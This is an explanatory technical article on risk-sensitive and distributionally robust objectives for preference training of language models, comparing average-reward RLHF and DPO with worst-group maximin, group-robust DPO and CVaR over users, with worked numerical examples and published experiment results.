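# Risk-Sensitive and Distributionally Robust Objectives for Preference Training When the Annotator Population Is Uncertain

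## Why the average over annotators depends on who they are

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the responses that people prefer. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate responses that people wrote. The people who supply the preferences are called annotators, labelers or raters, and they may be contractors, crowd workers or ordinary users. Their basic task is to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a reason for building the training signal from comparisons.

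Annotators disagree, and the standard methods average their preferences, so the result depends on how many annotators of each kind there are. A developer who trains on one mix of annotators and releases the model to a different mix of users has maximised the wrong average, and the training data may not show it. Researchers have proposed several objectives that guard against this mismatch, all of which modify the same standard objective. Some come from the study of financial risk, and others from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which optimises the worst expected value over a collection of distributions.

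### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, the response y_w that the annotator chose and the response y_l that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

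P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody observes the hidden reward, so developers estimate it. The reward model r_φ is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. They fit it by minimising the following loss, where E stands for the average over all the comparisons in the dataset:

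L(φ) = −E[ log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) ]

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against these scores. In this setting the language model is a policy π, a rule that gives each response y a probability π(y | x). Training looks for the policy that solves

max over π of E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β D_KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

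Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The term with Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt compete. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry model yields a loss in which the policy itself is the only unknown:

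L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

A developer can minimise this on a fixed file of preference pairs, without sampling from the model during training.

### The shares inside the average

Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss contains a symbol for the person who made the choice. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Suppose instead that they fall into groups, and that group g supplies a share p_g of the training data. Write u_g(π) for the reward that group g receives on average from policy π. The average-reward objective is then

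max over π of Σ_g p_g u_g(π)

The list of shares p is called the annotator mix, or nominal mix. These are shares of comparisons, not of annotators, so a contractor who labels ten times as many pairs as a colleague has ten times the weight. Preferences also depend on the mix of annotators within a single comparison. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the population's preference between responses A and B as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population would choose B. If the population changes, this probability can change even if no individual changes their mind.

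The standard methods aim for the weighted sum, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons does not generally recover the population's average reward. Suppose, in line with their two-type example, that 70% of users value a response 1 point above its alternative and the other 30% value it 10 points below. The average difference is −2.3, so the alternative should win. But the majority chooses the response 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the response wins about 51% of comparisons. The fitted reward difference is therefore slightly positive, and training favours the wrong response. This happens because a choice between two responses records which one a user prefers but very little about how strongly. For linear rewards and normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues prove that the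 fitted reward weights each user by the variance of that user's choices, so users who are nearly certain get almost no weight.

A group's influence is therefore its share multiplied by a second factor that no one chose. Reweighting the groups does not correct this, but fitting a separate reward model to each group does, though only to the extent that people within a group agree.

Demographic groups can differ in how they rate model responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses on five qualities, each on a five-point scale. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Ratings of the same response varied in 85.3% of cases, though this figure counts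 a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. They then fine-tuned models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on feedback from liberal, White and female participants scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better on the measured qualities than those trained on feedback from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively.

These gaps are modest, and every prompt in the study concerned gender, a topic on which groups probably differ more than on a technical topic such as spreadsheet formulas. Agreement within the groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Demographic labels thus seem to be a rough guide to who shares similar preferences, which is the grouping that matters for the objective.

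### Why the shares are uncertain

The most obvious problem is that annotators differ from users. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the paper describes them as "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values in language models, reports that about 75% were under 35 and 90% had a university degree. The survey found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

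Some evidence suggests that the choice of annotators matters less. Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. However, GPT-3 is a much weaker model, and the team called the experiment preliminary and asked for work on broader groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an article that shares its main title with the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, argues that the annotator pool has become much more diverse since OpenAI opened feedback to its users, who lived in 193 countries by January 2024. But users who choose to give feedback may differ from those who don't, so the share of each group in the population remains uncertain even with a wider pool.

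Whether a mismatch is a fault depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Designers who want to extend their own judgment should choose people who will reproduce it, and designers who want evidence about medical facts should choose people who know medicine. Representativeness matters when annotators provide evidence of what a community thinks or have authority because they represent it. Objectives that guard against a wrong annotator mix make most sense in those two cases. On questions of fact, these objectives could protect the views of a group whose members are mistaken.

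The second difficulty is that the sample is small, even when a developer recruits at random. Li and colleagues note that an estimate of the population's preference from m annotators has a variance that falls as 1/m. Collecting more comparisons from the same people does not increase m, so it does not make the sample's group shares more representative. InstructGPT's reward model had 33,000 training prompts, but only about 40 people labeled them. If 40 annotators were independent draws from the user population, the observed share of a group that makes up 25% of users would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A group that makes up 3% of users would be missing from about 30% of such samples, and reweighting the other annotators could not recover its preferences. Most InstructGPT comparisons also had only one label, for reasons of cost, which makes it hard to tell a minority preference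 from a careless click.

The third source of error is that the user population changes over time. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the share of users with typically feminine names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, counting only names its analysts could classify. A dataset that matched the users in January 2024 would have been 15 points off on this attribute by July 2025. The mix of languages has also shifted, and people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes further growth across age groups and countries. None of these figures measures preferences, and a population's composition can change without changing what it wants on average. But they show that the composition changes faster than developers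 are likely to repeat a large annotation effort.

### The robust objective

A developer who doubts p can write down a set U of mixes that seem possible, and ask for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them:

max over π of min over q in U of Σ_g q_g u_g(π)

U is the uncertainty set. One can read the formula as a game in which the developer picks a policy and an imagined opponent, who has seen it, picks the mix of users from U on which the policy scores worst. The developer's guarantee therefore covers only the mixes in U.

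Two choices of U mark the ends of the range. If U contains only p, the opponent has no choice to make and the formula is the average-reward objective again. If U contains every possible mix, the opponent can put all the weight on one group. Doing so is always the most damaging move, because a weighted average of the groups' rewards can never fall below the lowest of them. The objective becomes

max over π of min over g of u_g(π)

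Allowing every possible mix of annotator groups gives worst-group maximin, the rule behind MaxMin-RLHF, which does not depend on the group shares p. Most proposals fall between this and using p alone, and allow only mixes within a radius ρ of p. Choosing ρ means deciding how much average reward to give up for protection against other mixes.

Fairness, as well as uncertainty, can be a reason not to optimize the average preference, and it would apply even if the developer knew every group's share exactly. Ouyang and colleagues remarked that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target for text that mainly affects a minority, and that labels from members of that minority might then deserve more weight. Optimizing for the worst case over mixes near p addresses uncertainty about the shares. Maximin is easier to defend on grounds of fairness, since few developers believe that a group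 with 3% of the annotators could be the entire user base.

### Four groups and three policies

A small invented example shows how much the objectives can differ. Four groups of annotators have the shares below, and a developer must choose among three policies. The rewards are on a common scale.

| Group | Share | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |
| B | 25% | 6 | 7.5 | 5 |
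| C | 12% | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 3% | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Average under the nominal mix | | 7.98 | 7.755 | 5 |
| Minimum | | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The average-reward objective selects policy 1, which suits group A best and gives group D a reward of 0. Maximin selects policy 3, which raises the reward of group D, 3% of the annotators, to 5 but lowers the average reward by 2.98 points compared with policy 1. Neither objective selects policy 2, although its average reward is only 0.225 points below policy 1's and it leaves groups B, C and D each better off than policy 1 does.

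Optimizing over an intermediate set can find it. Let U contain every mix reachable from the nominal one by moving at most 10 percentage points of share between groups, which is a total variation distance of 0.10. The most damaging change moves ten points from the best-served group to the worst-served, which means from A to D under both policy 1 and policy 2. Policy 1 loses 0.10 × (10 − 0) and falls to 6.98. Policy 2 loses 0.10 × (8.5 − 2) and falls to 7.105. Policy 3 stays at 5 because it treats every group alike. Policy 2 now has the highest guaranteed value.

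The common scale is a strong assumption, because preference data cannot fix the zero point of a group's rewards. The Bradley-Terry model identifies only differences between rewards, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to a reward function leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding 6 to all of group D's rewards raises every policy's average by 0.18, so the average-reward objective still chooses the same policy. But the minima become 4, 6 and 5, and maximin switches from policy 3 to policy 2, although no member of D has changed a preference. Any method that compares reward levels across groups therefore needs a convention for the zero point, and its results are meaningful only if that convention is.

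### Worst cases and attitudes to risk

The robust objective can also be interpreted in terms of risk. Under policy 1, a person drawn at random from the nominal mix receives 10 with probability 0.60, 6 with probability 0.25, 4 with probability 0.12 and 0 with probability 0.03. A risk measure turns such a gamble into one number. The mean is one option, but a cautious designer may want a measure that gives more weight to the bad outcomes.

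Write V(u) for the number that a risk measure assigns to a list of group rewards u. Mathematicians who study finance call the measure coherent if it meets four conditions, which take this form for rewards:

- If every group's reward in u is at least as high as in v, then V(u) ≥ V(v).
- Adding a constant c to every group's reward adds c to V.
- Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies V by the same number.
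- V(u + v) ≥ V(u) + V(v), so that combining two gambles never makes the total riskier than its parts.

A standard duality theorem states that V is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set U of distributions such that

V(u) = min over q in U of Σ_g q_g u_g

In one direction, any minimum of this kind meets the first three conditions because weighted averages do. It meets the fourth because the opponent must use a single q when the gambles are combined but can choose a different q for each when they are separate. In the other direction, the third and fourth conditions make V a concave function that scales with its argument, and any such function is the lower envelope of the linear functions Σ_g w_g u_g that lie on or above it. The first condition forces the weights w_g to be non-negative, and the second forces them to sum to one. Each set of weights is therefore a distribution over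 groups, and U is the set of these distributions.

A designer who adopts a coherent attitude to risk therefore also chooses a set of populations to guard against. The mean corresponds to the set that contains only p, and the minimum to the set of all mixes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean outcome in the worst α fraction of cases, is also coherent, and its set lies between these two. The entropic value, −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)] for a random reward R and a risk aversion λ, fails the third condition. It corresponds instead to a worst case in which the opponent may choose any mix but is penalized for the mix's KL divergence from p.

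### The two uses of KL divergence

KL divergence can enter a robust training objective twice, in places that have nothing to do with each other. With a KL set around the annotator mix, the full RLHF objective reads

max over π of [ min over q with D_KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ρ of Σ_g q_g u_g(π) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The divergence next to β compares the response distributions of the trained and reference models, while the divergence next to ρ compares two distributions over people. A large β does not protect against a wrong annotator mix, because it keeps the model close to its starting point, which may already suit group A far better than group D. Raising ρ widens the range of user populations for which the guaranteed reward holds, and setting it to zero restores the average over the nominal mix, whatever the value of β.

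## Maximising the worst group's reward: MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization

Two papers turn worst-group maximin into a training method. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the policy on whichever group currently has the lowest reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the highest DPO loss of any group, without reward models. The two methods can prioritise different groups, because a group can have a high loss without having a low reward. This matters when some annotators are less consistent than others.

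### What a single reward model does to a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with an argument against fitting one reward model to everybody. Let P_g be the preference distribution of group g, meaning the probabilities with which its members prefer one response to another. A single reward model aims at the mixture Σ_g p_g P_g, because that mixture minimises the reward-model loss. With only two groups, the total variation distance between the mixture and group g is

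TV(P_g, Σ_h p_h P_h) = (1 − p_g) · TV(P_1, P_2)

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the mixture is four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's.

Their impossibility theorem extends this from preferences to policies. The alignment gap of group g is the value (reward minus KL penalty) that g would get from a policy trained on its own reward, minus the value it gets from the policy trained on the single reward. For linear reward functions, the theorem gives a lower bound on the gap of C · ε(1 − p_g). Here ε is the distance from g to some other group, minus the largest distance from any remaining group to that same group, and C depends on the features and on β. A smaller β makes C larger, since a policy with a weaker KL penalty follows the reward model's errors more closely. The proof squares an earlier inequality, so the factor should apparently be ε²(1 − p_g)², which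 is a weaker bound. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because it requires only that groups with different preferences have different optimal policies.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares the single-reward policy with one tailored to group g, and any shared policy, including one trained by maximin, falls short of that standard for some group. The theorem is a good reason to model the groups separately, but not a reason to prefer maximin over, say, a weighted average of the separate group rewards.

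### Finding the groups and training on the worst-off

Developers rarely know each group's reward function, or even who belongs to which group. MaxMin-RLHF estimates both with a version of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing the hidden groups and refitting the models. The developer fixes the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps until the assignments settle:

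1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together, which is the product of σ(r_g(x, y_w) − r_g(x, y_l)) over their comparisons.
2. Refit each reward model, with the usual loss, on the comparisons of the annotators now in its group.

Multiplying the probabilities across an annotator's comparisons makes long records informative. If one model typically gives the annotator's choices a probability of 70% and another gives them 60%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first model is only 1.17 to 1 after one comparison, but about 22 to 1 after twenty. The method therefore needs annotator identifiers and a fair number of comparisons per person. It assigns each annotator entirely to one group.

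The policy then solves

max over π of [ min over g of E[ r_g(x, y) ] ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each iteration, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy on that group's reward alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When a different group has the lowest average, training switches to that group.

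This selection compares reward levels across separately fitted models, so the models need a common zero point, but the published algorithm has no step that sets one.

### The experiments of 2024

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and prompts from a collection of film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues generated the preferences artificially, with 80% for positive sentiment and 20% for short responses. Standard RLHF with one reward model produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. This is a favourable case because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so one policy could please both.

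The larger experiment used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues built three pairs of groups with opposed instructions, such as preferring answers that a primary-school pupil could follow or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. They mixed 60 simulated training users from each pair, and the algorithm assigned every user to the correct group by its fourth iteration. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices poorly once the groups were unequal in size. On the pupil and PhD pair, its accuracy on those choices fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 48.8% at a ratio of 2:1 and 42.0% at 10:1, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

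GPT-4 also compared the trained policies' responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates in per cent. At a ratio of 10:1, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil level | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| PhD level | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
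| Informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the single-reward model at 10:1 by 10 to 15 points for the minority and does no worse for the majority. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data for their own method as evenly split between the two groups, and they give only one MaxMin result per pair. The single-reward model at 1:1 is therefore a fairer comparison, and against it the advantage is only 1 to 8 points. A win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single row is strong evidence, although all six point in the same direction. More importantly, the policy results do not seem to cover the case people would want the method for, in which the minority supplies little data.

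### What happens when the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested that case. MaxMin-RLHF fits the minority's reward model on the minority's comparisons only, so with linear rewards that model's error bound shrinks as 1/√N_g, where N_g is the number of comparisons from group g. A group with 1% of the data has a bound about ten times as wide as the whole dataset would give. Their alternative, *SharedRep-RLHF*, keeps the maximin objective but changes the reward models. All groups share one layer that extracts common traits and is trained on everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own small set of weights on those traits.

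They compared the two methods on film reviews with GPT-2 and on school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, again with artificial preferences. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted positive ones, preferably short. For the mathematics problems, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority mostly wanted elaborate, Socratic ones, but both gave some weight to a correct answer. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row comes from a maximin policy trained on the true scoring rules.

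| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell. The mathematics results are more erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and at 15% and 20% it served the minority better than SharedRep-RLHF did. The stated errors are only a few thousandths, which suggests they omit the variation between training runs.

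With a 1% minority on film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF gave the majority a score of 0.445, compared with 0.848 for the policy trained on the true rewards. The majority supplied 99% of the data but got only about half of the achievable score. A badly estimated minority reward model probably explains part of this gap, since the policy may spend much of its training on that model's errors. It can't be the whole explanation, because the majority's score was also low, at 0.523, when the minority supplied 20% of the data.

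In a third experiment, on dialogue, the majority was the worst-off group. SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score, but with a 1% minority it lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, so MaxMin-RLHF did better by the maximin criterion. Mukherjee and colleagues also claim an error bound for every group that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. This seems too optimistic, because it would apply even to a group with no comparisons, whose weights nobody could estimate. Sharing traits appears to help small minorities in most of these tests, but it doesn't remove the problem.

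### The worst-case DPO loss

Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group idea directly to DPO. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.) They assume that the developer knows each annotator's group, and they write the group into the prompt. If D_g is the set of comparisons from group g, the objective is

min over π of max over g of L_DPO(π; D_g) = min over π of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_DPO(π; D_g)

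The weights q range over every possible mix, and the training algorithm lets the policy and the opponent who sets q move in turn:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset. It comes from group g with probability p_g.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η ℓ / p_g), where ℓ is the DPO loss on this comparison and η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the policy's loss for this comparison, scaled by q_g / p_g.

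Dividing by p_g corrects for large groups being sampled more often. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and η is 0.5. After one comparison from each, the weights move from 50/50 to about 60/40. If the losses stayed the same, ten comparisons from each would bring the weights to 98/2. In practice, the policy improves on the first group in the meantime, which slows the shift.

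Ramesh and colleagues prove that for convex losses, which include the case of training only a model's final layer, the policy's parameters averaged over T steps approach the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. The bound also grows as the smallest group shrinks, so the same guarantee takes about eight times as many steps when that group's share is 3% rather than 25%. The guarantee covers only how well the algorithm solves the problem on the given data, and the solution can still overfit to a few unrepresentative comparisons.

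When the prompt includes the group's name, the policy can answer each group differently, so the groups need not compete. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the robust version of the KL-penalised reward objective then has the same solution as the ordinary one. Worst-group training would therefore not improve an unlimited policy with unlimited data. It can help real models because they share parameters between groups and because some groups are harder to learn. MaxMin-RLHF instead addresses the case where one policy must serve people whose group is unknown.

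Their synthetic experiments, with two groups and 300 comparisons, are consistent with this reading. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method did slightly better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Its advantage was much clearer when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

The experiment on real data used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The most popular answer in a country served as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one, which treats everyone in a country as if they agreed. Ramesh and colleagues replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, known as identity preference optimization (IPO), because DPO can become overconfident when each pair has only one label. Their graphs show that,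 averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss, a higher worst-country accuracy and a smaller spread between countries. The algorithm raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which would be Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order of the list. Japan had the most data, so the worst-off group was probably not a minority.

### High loss and low reward

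A group's reward measures how much its members value the responses that the policy gives. Its DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts their choices between fixed pairs. Suppose members of a group choose the first of two responses with probability a, while the policy implies a probability of b. The expected loss is then

−a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b) = H(a) + D_KL(a ‖ b)

H(a) is the entropy of the choices, which is large when they are inconsistent. Training can reduce only the second term.

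Suppose one group's labels are so noisy that its members choose the better response only 70% of the time. A policy that predicts exactly 70% has a loss of 0.61 on this group, the lowest possible. Members of a second group choose their preferred response 95% of the time, but the policy predicts only 60%, so its loss on them is 0.53, which a better policy could reduce to 0.20. The worst-case objective puts all the weight on the first group, where the loss can't fall, so reducing the second group's loss doesn't improve the objective. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, and min-max regret uses a similar idea.

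Ramesh and colleagues do not test noisy labels, but one of their synthetic experiments shows that a method can, for other reasons, have a lower worst-group loss and still do worse on worst-group reward. Two groups had different preferences, and the policy could not distinguish between the groups. Robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a larger worst-group reward error, which is the gap to the best available response. They attribute this to overfitting. Robust DPO did best on reward error in the same experiment, so the mismatch is not inevitable.

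Using rewards instead of losses avoids the entropy term, but noisy labels can still cause problems. Random labels make a group's fitted reward model give every response nearly the same score. If that score is below the other groups' rewards, MaxMin-RLHF will select the group at every step, and the updates will follow estimation error. Losses have the advantage of sharing a unit and needing no convention for the zero point.

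### The missing group shares

Neither objective depends on the annotator mix. Both treat a group that supplies 3% of the comparisons the same as one that supplies 60%, and would still do so if the smaller group supplied only 0.03%. That may be what fairness requires, but it ignores any rough estimate the developer has of the user population.

It also means a tiny or noisy group can decide the outcome. Splitting a group in two can lower the minimum reward but never raise it, so the result depends on how finely the population is divided. Reward estimates are least reliable for small groups, and taking the minimum tends to select estimates that are too low. If ten groups have the same true reward and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest estimate will be about 1.5 points too low on average.

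Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and suggest a compromise, with a parameter χ between 0 and 1:

(1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_DPO(π; D_g) + χ max over g of L_DPO(π; D_g)

The developer chooses the weights μ_g. If they match the annotator mix, the opponent controls only a fraction χ of the population. With χ = 0.1, a group that makes up 3% of annotators can receive at most 12.7% of the total weight. The paper leaves the choice of χ to future work.

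Power-mean welfare functions also range from the average to the minimum. For positive rewards, they replace the average with (Σ_g p_g u_g^s)^(1/s). Setting s = 1 gives the average, the limit at s = 0 is the geometric mean, and as s goes to −∞ only the lowest reward counts. For two equal groups with rewards of 1 and 4, these values are 2.5, 2 and 1. The parameter s expresses aversion to inequality, and the formula treats the group shares p_g as exact. A developer who learned the true shares would therefore have reason to shrink an uncertainty set to a single point, but no reason to change s. Adding a constant to every reward raises the worst case over a set of mixes by the same constant. The intermediate power means lack this property, so they are not worst cases over a set of mixes. In the example, adding 3 to both rewards raises the geometric mean from 2 to 5.29 rather than 5.

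## Conditional value-at-risk over users

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) brings the group shares back into the objective. CVaR over users is the mean reward of the worst-off fraction α of the population, where the developer chooses α. With α = 0.2, training maximises the average reward of the 20% of users whom the policy serves worst. With α = 1, it maximises the ordinary average, and a small enough α gives worst-group maximin.

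Because CVaR is taken over users here, the developer must average each user's reward over prompts and responses before ranking the users. A user who always receives 5 ranks equally with one who receives 10 half the time and 0 the other half, since both average 5. Ranking individual responses instead would give CVaR over responses, which guards against bad draws from the policy but does not account for whether the same users get them every time.

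A group can lie partly inside the worst-off fraction. In the four-group example, the worst-off 20% under policy 1 consists of all of group D (3%), all of group C (12%) and 5 of group B's 25 percentage points. Policy 1 therefore has a CVaR of

(0.03 × 0 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.05 × 6) / 0.20 = 3.9

### A threshold that training can adjust

Taken literally, the definition requires a new ranking of all users whenever the policy changes. In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published an equivalent form that replaces the ranking with a single number t. For rewards it reads

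CVaR_α(u) = max over t of t − (1/α) E[(t − u)₊]

The average runs over users drawn from the nominal mix, and (z)₊ equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let F(t) be the share of users whose reward is below t. Raising t by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and subtracts δF(t)/α through the second, so the formula's value increases until F(t) reaches α. The best t is therefore the reward at the boundary of the worst-off fraction α. For policy 1 at α = 0.2, this is group B's reward, 6, and the formula again gives 6 − 5 × (0.03 × 6 + 0.12 × 2) = 3.9.

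Since t is now just another variable, training can adjust it together with the policy:

max over π and t of t − (1/α) Σ_g p_g (t − u_g(π))₊ − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Expected reward is linear in the policy's response probabilities, so this objective is concave in π and t together, although it is not concave in the parameters of a neural network. One round of training has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's reward u_g by sampling responses from the current policy and scoring them with that group's reward model.
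2. Change t by η(1 − F(t)/α), where η is a step size.
3. Update the policy to raise the rewards of the groups below t, giving group g a weight of p_g/α, with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the policy stays at policy 1 while t settles. When t is just below 6, only groups C and D are under the threshold, so F(t) is 0.15 and t rises by 0.25η. When t is just above 6, group B is also under the threshold, so F(t) is 0.40 and t falls by η. The threshold therefore rises on four of every five steps and falls on the fifth. Group B counts only on that fifth step, with a weight of 1.25, so its average weight is 0.25. Groups C and D count on every step, with weights of 0.60 and 0.15, and group A never counts. MaxMin-RLHF would have trained on group D alone.

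The same procedure works without group labels if the developer treats every annotator as a group of one. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, notes that risk measures can even out a model's performance when individuals' sensitive characteristics are unknown. However, the developer needs a reward estimate for each annotator. As with maximin, the lowest estimates tend to be too low, so training would give some of its weight to people whose rewards happened to be underestimated.

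Averaging within groups removes much of this noise, but it also hides poorly served users in well-served groups, so CVaR over groups is never lower than CVaR over their members. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups, so a tail made of such groups would probably miss many of the worst-served users. Clusters of annotators who make similar choices, like those MaxMin-RLHF estimates, seem a better unit.

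A developer could also replace the rewards with DPO losses and minimise t + (1/α) Σ_g p_g (L_DPO(π; D_g) − t)₊. This avoids separate reward models, but inconsistent annotators would make up the tail, as they can dominate the worst-case DPO loss.

### The mixes that CVaR guards against

CVaR is coherent, so it must equal a worst case over some set of mixes. To find the set, note that (t − u_g)₊ is the largest value of w_g(t − u_g) when w_g may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Put this into the threshold form and write q_g for p_g w_g/α. The expression becomes

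max over t of min over q of t(1 − Σ_g q_g) + Σ_g q_g u_g, with 0 ≤ q_g ≤ p_g/α

Everything is linear in t and in q, so the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter. If the q_g did not sum to one, some choice of t would make the first term as large as one liked, which the opponent who picks q wants to avoid. The opponent must therefore pick a genuine mix, and

CVaR_α(u) = min over q of Σ_g q_g u_g, subject to q_g ≤ p_g/α and Σ_g q_g = 1

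*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines CVaR over subgroups with the same cap, but for losses instead of rewards. The opponent does best by giving the worst-off group as much weight as its cap allows, then the next worst-off, until the weights sum to one. Under policy 1 at α = 0.2, this gives D 15% of the weight, C 60% and B 25%, the same as the average weights from the training loop.

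Once α is no larger than the smallest share, every cap is at least 1, so the set contains every possible mix and CVaR becomes maximin. In the example, this happens at α = 0.03.

Because of the cap, α also expresses how wrong the annotator mix might be. Setting α = 0.2 allows for a large error, with any group's true share being up to five times its share of the training data. By comparison, the share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names grew by a factor of 1.4 in a year and a half, and any α up to 0.71 would have covered that change. Small samples can produce larger errors. A group that makes up a quarter of users has about a 4% chance of supplying five or fewer of 40 randomly drawn annotators, and covering that error requires an α of 0.5 or less.

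CVaR limits each group's weight to a multiple of its share of the annotators, so a tiny group cannot dominate the objective. At α = 0.2, a group with 0.1% of the annotators can receive at most 0.5% of the weight. The earlier set, which allowed 10 percentage points of weight to move anywhere, would let the same group reach 10.1%, and maximin would let it reach 100%. Splitting a group in two can still lower CVaR, but only slightly if the worse-off part is small.

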